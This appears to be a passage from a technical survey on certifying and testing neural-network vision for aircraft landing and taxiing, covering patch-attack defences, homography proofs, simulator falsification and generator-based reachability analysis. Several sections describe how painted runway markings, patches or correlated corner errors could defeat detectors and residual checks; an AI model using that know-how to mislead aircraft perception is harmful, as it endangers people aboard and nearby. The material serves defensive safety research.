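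On 224 × 224 LARD crops, three networks located the runway corners with mean errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels. They processed 30 to 60 frames a second on a laptop, since each frame needs only one run. The smallest network's predicted deviations were typically about one pixel and slightly too low, and the team suggests raising them by about 20% for safety-critical use. The validation images were a random fifth of LARD's training set, so they probably show the same runways as the training images. Calibration could be worse at an unfamiliar airport.

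The software uses the deviations in a residual check of the kind used with protection levels. It divides each corner's mismatch by its stated deviation and rejects the frame if the sum of the squares is too large. In one real failure, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No aircraft position fits such a set of corners, so the sum was large and the check rejected the frame. When the team imposed the same error on all the validation images, the sums were clearly separate from the normal ones.

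Four corners give eight image coordinates, and estimating six pose values from them leaves the check only two independent mismatches to test. Valentin and colleagues note that detection gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated and fails completely when the correlation is perfect. An attacker could aim for correlated errors, and could also inflate the stated deviations, because the same network outputs them.

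## Certificates against patches and painted markings

A patch attack may change one small region of the image in any way at all, but leaves the rest alone. If $r$ is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, the altered image is

$$x' = (1-r)\odot x + r\odot z$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and $z$ can hold any pixel values. The budget is the size of the region, and the attacker usually chooses its position. On an aircraft, the region could be a dead insect on the camera window, a repair to the runway surface, or a pattern that somebody has painted there.

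Norm certificates offer almost no protection against patches and painted markings. White paint on dark asphalt can change a pixel by half of full scale, and an ℓ∞ budget that large would also let an attacker turn the whole frame grey. Even a small painted square has an ℓ2 norm many times larger than the radii certified so far.

Printed patches can fool a detector from the air. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put patterns on car roofs and in strips on the ground around a car, then photographed them from a tall building and from a drone 60 m up. In their examples, the detector's confidence that a car was present fell from above 0.9 to between 0.29 and 0.40. The strips are more like a runway marking than the roof patterns are, because they hid the car without touching it. But the cameras looked steeply down at the patterns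 from close range, whereas a landing aircraft sees the ground almost edge-on.

### How large a painted square looks

Take a 10 m square of paint at the point where a 3° glide path meets the runway, and a camera with 4,096 pixels across 60°. The camera's focal length $f$ is 2,048/tan 30° ≈ 3,547 pixels. Assume flat ground, no lens distortion, wings level, and a square with its sides parallel to the runway. From a distance $d$, a square of side $s$ appears

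$$\frac{fs}{d} \text{ pixels wide and about } \frac{fs\,\sin 3°}{d} \text{ pixels high}$$

| Distance to the square | Width × height in pixels | Share of a 4096 × 3000 frame |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 12 × 0.6 | 0.00006% |
| 1,000 m | 35 × 1.9 | 0.0005% |
| 300 m | 118 × 6.2 | 0.006% |
| 150 m | 236 × 12 | 0.02% |

The shallow angle compresses the square nineteenfold along the runway. At 1 km it covers about two rows of pixels, so no detailed pattern fits in it, and the attacker has much less freedom than $z$ allows. The square's area in the image grows with the inverse square of the distance. Paint at the threshold, 300 m before the touchdown point, grows faster because the aircraft passes above it. From 100 m away it is about 75 pixels high, compared with 19 for paint at the touchdown point. A 5° bank also tilts the 35-pixel strip across about three more rows.

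Published certificates often assume a patch that covers 1% of the image. A painted square 1 km away would have to be more than 400 m on a side to cover that much of this frame.

### The masking argument

The defence covers part of the image with a blank mask, runs the network, moves the mask and repeats. If the patch is at most $p$ pixels wide and the mask moves in steps of $s$ pixels, a mask of width

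$$m = p + s - 1$$

will cover the whole patch in at least one position. On a 224 × 224 image with a 32 × 32 patch, six positions in each direction need steps of up to 33 pixels and masks 64 pixels wide. That makes 36 masked copies.

At least one of the 36 masked copies contains no trace of the patch, so the network's answer on that copy is the same as it would be without the attack. If all 36 answers agree, they must match that one. An attacker can make the answers disagree, which triggers an alarm, but can get a unanimous wrong answer only if the network is already wrong on the copy without the patch.

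Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, extended this idea to recover the correct class instead of raising an alarm:

1. If all the masked copies agree, the software outputs their answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each copy that dissents from the majority and adds a second mask in all 36 positions. If the first mask already covers the patch, these copies are all clean and should agree. If it doesn't, one of the second masks will cover the patch and should reveal the correct class, so a wrong answer cannot be unanimous.
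3. The software outputs the first dissenting answer that survives this test. If none survives, it outputs the majority answer.

To certify a test image, the software checks that the network classifies the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 666 combinations, including each mask on its own. If the network classifies all of them correctly, no patch of the assumed size can change the final answer. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works for any classifier, but it requires a clean image and the correct label.

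On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network. The certified share fell to 46.1% for a patch of 64 × 64 pixels and to 20.5% for a patch of 112 × 112 pixels, which covers a quarter of the image. In a separate test on 1,000 images, PatchCleanser classified 69.9% correctly under the strongest attack and certified 63.6%, so the bound is fairly tight.

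Repeated inference makes the method slow. With 36 masks, processing an image took 672 milliseconds on one graphics processor, compared with 17 for an ordinary pass. Using only four masks cut this to 79 milliseconds, but the masks had to be larger and the certified share fell to 44.3%.

Certified accuracy also depends on the patch's shape. When Xiang and colleagues allowed any rectangle covering 1% of the image, certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for squares. For runway images, a designer could avoid some of this loss by specifying wide, flat masks, since the glide path largely determines the shape of ground markings in the image.

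### From classes to boxes

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) gave the first certificates against patches that hide objects from a detector. A second network estimates whether there is an object at each position in the image. It bases each estimate on a window of 33 × 33 pixels, so a patch can corrupt only the estimates near it. If this network finds an object where the ordinary detector has no box, the system raises an alarm. For a certified object, the system is guaranteed either to detect some part of the object or to raise an alarm.

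*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) returned to masking. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and blanks out each side of each line in turn, which gives 120 masked copies. If a line misses the patch, one of that line's two copies hides the whole patch, so the designer doesn't need to know the patch's size or shape in advance. It then merges the boxes detected in the masked copies with those from the full image.

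The table shows the share of objects certified against a square patch covering 1% of the image. Both systems use the same ordinary detector, YOLOR. "Far" means the patch is more than 10% of the image away from the object. These versions do not certify the object's class.

| Dataset | Defence | Patch far away | Patch close by | Patch over the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | DetectorGuard | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
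| Pascal VOC | ObjectSeeker | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% |
| KITTI | DetectorGuard | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| KITTI | ObjectSeeker | 82.6% | 49.0% | 10.3% |

ObjectSeeker certifies far more objects than DetectorGuard and lowers clean average precision by only about one point. DetectorGuard raised false alarms on 5.2% of clean VOC images and 0.2% of clean KITTI images. Over the 720 frames of a two-minute approach, the VOC rate would produce about 37 false alarms and the KITTI rate about one.

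The certified property is weak, however, because an object counts as certified if a box is guaranteed to overlap any part of it. The KITTI figure of 82.6% can therefore exceed the detector's 80% recall on clean images, which requires an IoU of 0.5. A stricter version of ObjectSeeker certified an IoU of 0.5 for 48.3% of VOC objects, but only against distant patches.

The certificate also covers attacks that hide objects, but not attacks that create false ones. ObjectSeeker keeps any box detected in a masked copy unless a box detected in the full image already covers most of it. An attacker who wants to create a false runway therefore has 120 extra chances to do so.

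With ten lines in each direction instead of 30, processing an image 1,280 pixels across took 771 milliseconds on one graphics processor and 117 on eight. At 640 pixels, eight processors took 40 milliseconds, with almost no loss of certified recall for distant patches. That would fit within the landing pipeline's 167 milliseconds per frame if the aircraft could carry the hardware.

### Work since ObjectSeeker

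Later papers have mostly improved the certificates for classifiers. *PatchCURE* (2023) applies PatchCleanser's double masking to feature maps inside the network as well as to images. This can save time because the early layers run only once, but those layers must keep the patch's influence local. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still ranks PatchCleanser as the best defence for single labels, and extends it to classifiers that list every kind of object in an image. Such a list could confirm that a runway is present, but not locate it. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the correct class stays among the network's top few guesses. This guarantee is not useful when there is only one class.

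Two other methods are more relevant to flight. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies alarms even for images that the network misclassifies or whose masked copies it assigns to different classes. An alarm may be enough for an aircraft with other instruments, although an attacker could then keep the camera system out of use. *MRCert* (2026) deals with camera images that may already contain a patch when the software tries to certify them. PatchCleanser cannot certify an image if a patch has already changed the network's answer, because the network misclassifies the masked copies in which the patch is still visible. MRCert can certify some of these images, but its accuracy on clean images is slightly lower.

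It is unclear whether a newer method outperforms ObjectSeeker for bounding boxes, or whether anyone has tested a certified patch defence on images of runways, taxiways or intruders. The conclusions about aircraft below are therefore inferences from general-purpose classifiers and detectors.

### Runways and their corners

The landing pipeline's enlarged crop still contains the whole runway if the detector's box covers at least half of it. ObjectSeeker's proof gives a lower bound on this coverage:

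$$\frac{0.6\,|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b_{gt}|}{|b_{gt}|}$$

Here $b_m$ is the box found in a masked copy, $b_{gt}$ is the true box, the vertical bars denote area, and $b_m \setminus b_{gt}$ is the part of $b_m$ outside the true box. The factor is 0.6 because the software discards $b_m$ if a box on the full image covers more than 60% of $b_m$. Therefore, $b_m$ must cover at least 83% of the runway to guarantee half of it.

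The painted square at the touchdown point makes that impossible at 1 km if the detector's box covers only the visible part of the runway. On a runway 45 m wide and 3,000 m long, the strip of paint crosses the runway's box 37% of the way up. A mask that removes the strip leaves at most 63% of the box, so the guaranteed coverage is at most 0.38. It will often be lower, because 30 lines across 3,000 rows are 97 rows apart and the runway's box is only about 215 rows high. Raising the threshold from 60% to 90% could increase the bound to 0.57 but would leave more duplicate boxes on clean images.

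PatchCleanser's smaller masks have a similar problem on a full frame. For 36 masks to cover the paint wherever it lies in 4096 × 3000 pixels, each must be about 710 × 500 pixels, which is larger than the whole runway. Masking works better on the 128 × 128 crop, where the paint touches at most 8 × 2 pixels and each of the 36 masks is 28 × 23 pixels, enough to hide about a third of the runway's box. Masking the crop certifies only the stage after it, and a patch that fools the detector would still move the crop.

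The argument also applies to numerical outputs. If the masked copies of a taxiway image all give offsets between 0.2 m and 0.5 m, no estimate can differ by more than 0.3 m from the one for the copy that is free of the patch. This check needs no label, so a monitor could run it in flight. The range will be narrow only if the network does not depend on any single region of the image.

That condition is hard to meet for a network that relies on the runway's corners. Grass-coloured paint over one near corner could move its apparent position inward by 10 m, or 35 pixels from 1 km away. The near end of a 45 m runway would then look 35 m wide, and the distance computed from the near corners alone would be about 1,290 m instead of 1 km. Masking the paint doesn't bring the corner back. Extra keypoints would help, and so would relying on the runway's sidelines, as Daedalean does, because a 10 m patch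 can hide only part of a sideline.

### Small intruders

If the assumed patch is large enough to cover a distant aircraft in the image, the attacker can fill the patch with the colours of the sky behind the aircraft. The image is then identical to one of empty sky, so no method that uses only this frame, including masking, can detect the aircraft without also raising an alarm over empty sky.

A 1% patch on the 4096 × 3000 frame is about 350 pixels on a side. A light aircraft with an 11 m wingspan is 39 pixels wide at 1 km and fits inside that patch until it is about 110 m away. Xiang and colleagues found that 47.2% of objects in COCO, a dataset of general photographs, are smaller than their 1% patch. Xiang and Mittal argue that missing a large nearby object is much more serious than missing a small distant one. That argument is less reassuring for aircraft, because two flying head-on at 60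 m/s each close a 1 km gap in about eight seconds.

A certificate is still possible for patches that are smaller than the intruder or don't overlap it. An insect on the window could fall into either group, but it could also cover the intruder. Later frames might not help, because an aircraft on a collision course stays in almost the same place in the window while both aircraft fly straight.

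## Proofs and tests over camera motion and runway geometry

Turning the camera changes nearly all of the image, often by large amounts, while a patch changes only a small part. Yet the six numbers of a pose are enough to describe any camera movement.

In the earlier example of an aircraft 3,000 m short of the runway, the camera's frame is 1024 pixels wide and spans 60°. A yaw (a turn to the left or right) of 1° moves the middle of the image by about 15 pixels. The near end of the runway is 13 pixels wide, so it moves entirely onto pixels that previously showed grass. If white paint has a value of 0.8 and grass has 0.3, some pixels change by 0.5. As with painted markings, an ℓ∞ ball large enough to contain that change also contains a uniform grey frame, so no useful runway detector could pass the test. The images that the camera can produce between 0° and 1° of yaw form a curve through a space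 of 3.1 million dimensions, so a proof needs to cover only images on or near that curve.

### From camera pose to pixel position

A team from Joby Aviation and Safe Intelligence does this in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. When a camera photographs a flat surface from two poses, one 3 × 3 matrix, called a homography, links the two images:

$$H = K\Big(R - \tfrac{1}{d}\,t\,n^{\top}\Big)K^{-1}$$

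$K$ contains the camera's focal length and image centre. $R$ and $t$ are the rotation and the movement between the two poses, and $n$ and $d$ give the direction and distance of the surface as seen from the first pose. Multiplying $H$ by a pixel position written as $(u_0, v_0, 1)$ gives three numbers. Dividing the first two by the third produces perspective and gives the new position.

For a pure yaw ψ, $t$ is zero and the surface drops out of the formula, so the result holds for scenery of any shape. To fill pixel $(u, v)$ of the turned image, the software looks up the original image at

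$$u_0 = x_c + f\,\frac{f\sin\psi + (u-x_c)\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi - (u-x_c)\sin\psi} \qquad v_0 = y_c + f\,\frac{v-y_c}{f\cos\psi - (u-x_c)\sin\psi}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $(x_c, y_c)$ is the image centre. For a yaw of 1° and a focal length of 887 pixels, the central pixel takes its value from a point 15.5 pixels to its right. A pixel at the right-hand edge takes its value from 20.9 pixels further right, which is outside the original frame, so the software has to make something up. The team used black for its benchmark tests. On CIFAR-10, with yaw of up to 2.5°, filling the gap with repeated image content instead raised the certified share from 34% to 42%. A real camera would see new scenery there, which neither version covers.

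### Enclosing each pixel between straight lines

As the yaw angle grows, the point that supplies a pixel's value slides across the original image, and the pixel brightens and darkens as this point crosses the runway markings. A verifier for linear properties can't use such a curve directly. The software therefore encloses each curve between straight lines, as follows for the lower side:

1. It divides the yaw range in two and fits a line to the curve in each part, using sampled angles. The line may still rise above the curve between samples.
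2. It looks for the largest such overshoot, $J$. If $J$ can change by at most $L$ per degree, then between angles $a$ and $b$ it cannot exceed
$$\frac{J(a)+J(b)}{2} + \frac{L\,(b-a)}{2}$$
   If this ceiling is more than a chosen tolerance above the largest overshoot found so far, the software halves the interval and tries again.
3. It lowers the line by the largest overshoot plus the tolerance, which puts the line below the curve at every angle.

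Suppose the overshoot is 0 at one end of a half-degree interval and 0.02 at the other, and $L$ is 0.4 per degree. The ceiling is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11, which is 0.09 above the larger sampled value. With a tolerance of 0.01, the software splits the interval. After four halvings, each piece is about 0.03° wide and the ceiling is at most about 0.006 above the largest sampled value, so the search stops.

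All of this depends on a correct $L$, which the team derives from the position formulas. If $L$ were too small, the ceiling would be invalid. An April 2026 update added a term that had been missing from $L$ in the code, but the errata do not state whether the correction changed any results.

The team then passes the lines to the verifier Venus, which it modified so that bound propagation tracks how every pixel depends on the same yaw angle. If each pixel had only a fixed range, Venus would have to treat the pixels as independent, which would bring back much of the looseness of the ℓ∞ ball.

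The paper claims times up to 89% shorter and bounds up to 7% tighter than those of PWL, an earlier method by Batten and colleagues, but these figures come from different tests. For 5° rotations of CIFAR-10 images, the average time fell by 89%, from 910 to 99 seconds, but the bounds were only 1% tighter. For 20° rotations, the bounds were 7% tighter and the time fell by 40%. Both tests rotated the images within their own plane, because PWL cannot handle perspective.

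Robustness is much harder to prove for larger camera movements. On handwritten digits, the certified share was 76% for yaw of up to 1°, 25% for up to 5°, and zero for up to 10°. Splitting a wide range into several narrow ones and proving each separately could help, but would take more computing.

### The runway classifier

The team's aviation example is a network that reports whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. They trained a small network on LARD images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, leaving out those in which the runway was neither clearly present nor practically absent. They used no robust training, but did add randomly rotated, shifted and skewed copies of the images. On the test images, the network recognised 161 visible runways and missed 26. It also wrongly reported a visible runway in 36 of the 469 images without one.

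Venus certified 16% of the tested images for camera movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. The paper lists no counterexamples for this network and gives no count of timeouts, so these percentages are lower bounds on the share of images for which it is robust.

The 16% is surprisingly low. If the 32 pixels span 60 degrees, moving the camera 10 cm sideways at a distance of 1,000 m shifts the runway by about 0.003 pixels. Even at 150 m, close to the shortest distance in LARD, the shift is below 0.02 pixels. A likely cause is the tolerance in the pixel bounds. It was 0.01 in the benchmark tests, and if the runway test used the same value, every pixel could vary independently by at least 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels, in addition to the change caused by the movement. At the same noise level, Venus proved robustness for none of 20 images for Boeing's taxiing classifier and refuted it for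 ten. Bounds with a smaller tolerance would take longer to compute, but many more images might be certified.

The figure for rotations is easier to explain, because 1° of yaw shifts the whole image by about half a pixel at this size. Aircraft routinely turn by more than 1°, so even a much better result at that angle would cover little of an approach.

### Searching the whole pose chain

A classifier's answer should stay the same when the camera moves a little, but an estimate of the aircraft's position should change when the aircraft moves. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) avoids this difficulty by testing roll, which tilts the image without changing the aircraft's position. In the pipeline it tests, YOLOv8-Pose, a detector that also outputs keypoints, proposes runways with four corners each. A selection step keeps the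 proposal with the highest confidence, and a solver computes the aircraft's position. The position error must stay below 1,000 m.

They search for the worst roll angle with GeoRobust, which uses an optimisation method called DIRECT. For a range of ±15°, DIRECT tests 0°, divides the range into thirds, and tests −10° and +10°. It then keeps dividing the intervals that could contain the worst error under some assumed rate of change in the error. These may be wide intervals, where the error could be much higher away from the tested angle, or narrow ones whose tested error is already high.

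DIRECT works without a known limit on how fast the error changes, so it doesn't produce a bound on the error. If the error were known to change by at most 100 m per degree, errors below 500 m at every whole degree would prove a maximum of 550 m. Without such a limit, a finite set of tests doesn't bound the error at untested angles. Theau and Ducoffe show that the search eventually converges on the worst case if the same proposal ranks highest throughout, the corners move at a limited rate, and the solver never reaches an unstable configuration.

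The first condition is doubtful where the result matters. When the detector fails to detect the runway, the experiment records an error of 5,000 m, so the error jumps at that angle and has no finite rate of change there. Theau and Ducoffe also list coplanar keypoints as a possible cause of solver instability, and the four corners of a runway are almost coplanar.

| Test | Position error |
|---|---|
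| Unaltered images, true corners | Median 70 m |
| Unaltered images, detected corners | Median 201 m |
| Roll up to ±10°, contrast factor 0.7 to 1.4 | Median worst case above 1,000 m after a two-second search |
| Roll up to ±30°, contrast factor 0.4 to 2.5 | Above 1,000 m for nearly all images |

The first two rows cover 1,000 images from LARD 2.0, and the others cover a random 100. A threshold of 1,000 m is very loose for a landing, so the failures are serious, although the averages mix wrong positions with missed runways. Within 2,600 m of the runway, a roll range of about ±15° was enough to make 90% of the images fail. At longer distances, the range needed was about ±30°, which is near the steepest bank an airliner normally uses.

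A gradient attack on the same two parameters did worse than random guessing in many of the tests. In the third row of the table, the median error it found levelled off at about 500 m. PGD works well on pixels because it can move in millions of directions, but with one or two parameters it gets stuck at the nearest local peak. A claim of robustness to camera motion is therefore especially weak if it relies on a gradient attack having failed.

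GeoRobust narrowed its search to less than 20% of the range within ten rounds. Theau and Ducoffe describe the rest as discarded safe regions, but standard DIRECT can return in later rounds to intervals it passed over, so those regions have only been set aside for now. They suggest giving the intervals still being searched to an exact verifier, but its proof would cover only those intervals.

### Putting the camera inside the network

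The homography method calculates how a real photograph would change. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) instead calculates the entire image from the aircraft's position. The scene consists of two lines, the left and right edges of a runway 40 m wide and 3,000 m long. Each pixel is 1 if a line crosses it and 0 otherwise.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry express this camera as a ReLU network with hand-set weights, then attach it to the front of the landing controller. The combined network takes the aircraft's state as its input, so an ordinary verifier can check a whole region of positions at once. Perspective projection divides by distance, which a ReLU network cannot do exactly, so they replace the aircraft's coordinates with the image positions of the ends of the runway lines. In these coordinates, testing whether a line crosses the edge of a pixel only requires comparing the signs of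 a few sums, which ReLUs can do.

The safety check covers the closed loop, meaning that each steering command affects the next image:

1. Divide the new coordinates into 16³ = 4,096 cubes.
2. Compute the controller's command at the centre of each cube, and where the aircraft would go next.
3. Find how far the command may differ within a cube before the aircraft could reach an unsafe state. The answer was 1.1 radians per second.
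4. Use a verifier to check that the command never differs from its central value by more than that.

They report that the controller passed. Step 3 took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds for each limit they tried. Step 4 took an average of 76 seconds per cube, so all 4,096 cubes would take about 86 hours.

The result is a closed-loop proof, which none of the image-by-image certificates provides, but it covers a very simple case. The images are 16 × 16 pixels, the controller commands only pitch, and the check extends 20 steps, or two seconds, ahead. The unsafe state is a single combination of position and pitch, so avoiding it falls far short of guaranteeing a good landing. The tolerance of 1.1 radians per second (63 degrees per second) is also very large. The method scales badly because the camera network needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line, or about 17,000 per line for these images and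 21 million for a 640 × 480 frame.

### An estimator with a certified error

Real images contain more than two lines. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, use the same camera model to remove everything else. They divide the possible aircraft states into regions and compute in advance which pixels the runway could occupy in each one. For a new image, the software applies each region's mask and tests whether the remaining pixels form lines at an angle and position that fit the region. The region that fits must contain the aircraft. An ordinary, unverified network then estimates the state from the filtered image, and if its answer falls outside the region, the software substitutes the region's centre. The error then satisfies

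$$\|\xi - \hat\xi\| \le 4 L_h \delta$$

where ξ is the true state, $\hat\xi$ is the estimate, δ is the size of the region in image coordinates, and $L_h$ is the Lipschitz constant of the conversion from those coordinates back to the aircraft's state. The bound loosens quickly with distance, for the same reason that one pixel of error cost 24 m at 1,000 m from the runway and 210 m at 3,000 m.

This is a bound on the distance from the truth, which a robustness certificate does not give. It assumes that nothing else in the scene looks like a runway, which rules out a parallel runway and perhaps a taxiway, and that no stray pixels appear where the runway's lines could be. The model only adds clutter to a complete runway, so it does not cover an object that hides part of an edge.

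The test used an event camera, which responds to changes in brightness and produces black-and-white outlines, to view a 0.2 × 0.3 m model runway from less than two metres away. Preparing the masks took about nine hours for 27 regions, which together covered only 20 cm of height, 20 cm of distance and 0.2 radians of pitch. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report the final error for two of the 1,320 images, 0.078 and 0.045, without units. These errors are not impressive, because always guessing the middle of the covered range would be off by at most 0.1 m in height or distance and 0.1 radians in pitch.

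### Assumptions that carry the proofs

| Assumption | Where it can fail |
|---|---|
| Flat scene | If the far end of a 3,000 m runway is 10 m higher than the near end, it appears about two pixels higher in a 1024-pixel frame from 1,000 m out. |
| Known lens | If the focal length is 1% too long, a corner 400 pixels from the image centre is four pixels out of place. |
| Nothing hidden | A vehicle, a tree or the aircraft's own nose may cover part of the runway from one pose and not from another. |
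| Fixed lighting | Turning toward the sun changes glare and exposure, while the formulas only move existing brightness around. |

The homography proofs need a flat scene only when the camera changes position, and small slopes matter little over a movement of 10 cm. For a sideways movement, the formula treats the whole frame as ground, so it shifts everything above the horizon in the wrong direction. Santa Cruz and Shoukry's model depends much more on flatness and the lens because it draws the whole runway from scratch, and an error of two pixels could put the aircraft in the wrong region.

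### Looking for failures in a simulator

Simulator tests can include hills, hidden objects and a complete flight, but they don't provide a proof. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues used X-Plane to test a landing pipeline for a twin-engine Beechcraft Baron 58 over the last 800 m of an approach to Ann Arbor's airport. A YOLO network finds the runway, feature matching against stored pictures locates its corners, and a solver computes the pose for the autopilot.

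The limits for a good approach included a sideways speed below 1.5 m/s and a path within 0.7° of the 3° glide slope. A tool called Breach then searched for conditions that would break one of the limits. It first added noise to the autopilot's inputs one at a time, with vision switched off. The system tolerated errors of 6.5 m in sideways position, 2° in roll and 15% in distance, but this evidence is weak because Breach tried only five samples at each noise level. The vision system's average errors were much smaller, at 0.28 m sideways and 4.4 m in distance, and landings from the correct glide path met all the limits.

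Next, the team started the approach from a 21 × 21 grid of positions up to 10 m off the path.

| Acceptable starting offset | True position supplied | Position from vision |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways | −6 to 7 m | −4 to 6 m |
| Vertical | −9 to 8 m | −7 to 6 m |

Some of the failures with vision happened because the aircraft swung so violently that the runway left the camera's view, which made the pose estimate fail and then the landing. None of the single-image certificates would have revealed this, since each covers changes to one frame and not the aircraft's motion between frames. Using vision also blurred the boundary between starting points that led to successful landings and those that didn't, so a successful landing from one point is weak evidence that a landing from a metre away would succeed.

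Breaking a limit is not always dangerous. Shoouri and colleagues checked their limits against recordings of two real flights, one by an airliner and one by a light aircraft, and both flights broke the limit on forward speed. The simulations also had no wind, which would push the aircraft off the path throughout the approach and could make the runway leave the picture more often.

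## Proofs over images produced by a generative model

A flight simulator can render shadows, hills and worn paint. A verifier can analyze a neural network trained to imitate the simulator's images, but not the rendering program itself. In 2021, Katz and colleagues used such a network to prove properties of a whole taxi run.

Their generator $g$ takes the aircraft's offset $p$, its heading error θ and a few latent numbers $z$, and outputs an image. The latent numbers stand for everything else that changes the picture, such as how far along the runway the aircraft is. Joining the generator to the perception network $f$ gives one network that goes from the true state to the estimated state:

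$$(\hat p, \hat\theta) = f\big(g(p,\theta,z)\big)$$

The image is now a hidden layer, so with two latent numbers the verifier has four uncertain inputs instead of one per pixel. It can check every image the generator can produce for, say, offsets between 2.0 and 2.2 m. Santa Cruz and Shoukry's hand-built camera network works the same way but can render only runway lines.

### The taxiing generator

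Katz and colleagues shrank the original 200 × 360-pixel colour images to 8 × 16 greyscale images. The controller takes these small images as input, so the proof applies to a very simple controller, not to a full-size taxiing network.

They trained the generator as a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN). A second network, the discriminator, takes an image and a state as input and learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator was still hard to verify, so they trained a smaller, fully connected network to reproduce its output and verified that network instead.

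The proof covers only images generated with both latent numbers between −0.8 and 0.8. If the numbers ranged from −1 to 1 in training, this includes 64% of the possible combinations.

### From single images to a taxi run

The aircraft rolls at a constant speed $v$ of 5 m/s, and its state changes according to

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta_k \qquad\qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi_k$$

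where φ is the steering angle, $L$ is the 5 m between the front and back wheels, and Δt is 0.05 s. The controller looks at a new image once a second and holds its steering angle in between.

The software divides the possible states into 128 × 128 cells, each about 17 cm of offset by 0.47° of heading. Forward reachability then works out where the aircraft could go:

1. For each cell that the aircraft could occupy, a verifier bounds the steering angle over every state in the cell and every permitted latent value.
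2. The equations of motion turn these bounds into a box of possible states one second later.
3. The software marks every cell that the box touches, then repeats the process from those cells.

If the set of marked cells stops changing, the aircraft can never leave those cells, so the result holds for a taxi run of any length. Backward reachability starts with the set of cells beyond the runway's edge, which is 10 m from the centreline. It then repeatedly adds every cell from which the aircraft might reach a cell already in the set. The aircraft can start safely from any cell outside the final set.

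Katz and colleagues started the forward analysis from all offsets up to 10 m and all headings up to 10°. The reachable set shrank toward the centreline and settled after 16 seconds. The backward analysis proved some starting cells safe and was inconclusive for others. Some of the inconclusive cells are unsafe whatever the controller does. For example, an aircraft 9.9 m from the centreline and pointing 10° outward crosses the edge in about a tenth of a second. The paper gives no computing time.

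The guarantee of staying within 10 m is much weaker than Boeing's limit of 1.5 m. It also doesn't cover deliberate attacks. In the adaptive stress tests on a similar small network, pixel changes of about seven grey levels steered the aircraft off the taxiway. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the generator never learned to produce such changes.

### Why the reachable set is too large

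Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline with a heading error between 4° and 5°, and perception is perfect. The controller steers by −0.44 times the heading error, which after one second cuts the error to about 56% of its initial value. The true range of heading errors is then 2.24° to 2.80°.

The 2021 method bounds the steering angle separately, at −2.20° to −1.76°, and adds this range to the range of headings, giving 1.80° to 3.24°. This pairs the smallest heading error with the strongest correction, which the controller makes only for the largest error. The range widens from 1° to 1.44° when it should narrow to 0.56°.

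Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, call this one-step error. A second problem, multi-step error, comes from rounding each box outward to whole cells. They found an extreme case in a car's emergency braking system, where the cells are 0.6 m long and the steps last 0.05 s. A car 60 m from an obstacle and moving at no more than 0.3 m/s travels at most 1.5 cm per step, but this is enough for its box to touch the next cell. The analysis then assumes the car could be anywhere in that cell. After about a hundred steps, it concludes that the nearly stationary car could have reached the obstacle, and the method can't prove any starting state safe.

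To address one-step error, they analyse the generator, the controller and the equations of motion as one function, which keeps the link between each heading and its correction. They first tried α,β-CROWN, but its initial bounds on the steering angle exceeded 90°, where the tangent is infinite. They then switched to nnenum, a verifier that tracks exactly how a ReLU network's outputs depend on its inputs, and replaced the sine and tangent with straight lines plus an error margin.

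To reduce multi-step error, they unroll the loop by chaining two copies of the combined function, so the aircraft moves through two control steps before the software rounds anything to cells.

| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | 55 | 661 | Not reported |
| Combined function, one step at a time | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
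| Combined function, two steps at a time | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

The final set from the 2021 method is 175% larger than that from the two-step method. In this comparison, the 2021 method took 22 seconds of taxiing to settle, not 16. Unrolling a second step took 77 times as long to compute, because it doubles the size of the network and adds two more latent inputs. These computing times are totals across several machines, normalised to one machine. Cai and colleagues did not go beyond two steps for taxiing.

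The smaller sets matter most when there is little margin, because a coarser analysis can then fail to prove that a safe aircraft stays on the taxiway. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, and starting offsets of up to 9 m, only the two-step method could prove this. With a less thoroughly trained controller, both new methods could prove it, but the 2021 method could not.

### Newer generators

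The taxiing generators have improved since then, but their images are no larger. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) still uses 8 × 16 pixels. Its main change is to record physical quantities, such as lighting, with each simulated image and use them as the generator's latent inputs. A proof over a range of these inputs then covers a stated range of conditions, at least as the generator depicts them. A GAN's latent inputs have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which conditions a range of ±0.8 covers.

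They compared generators on images not used in training. The root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical difference per pixel, and structural similarity (SSIM) is 1 for identical images.

| Taxiing generator | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
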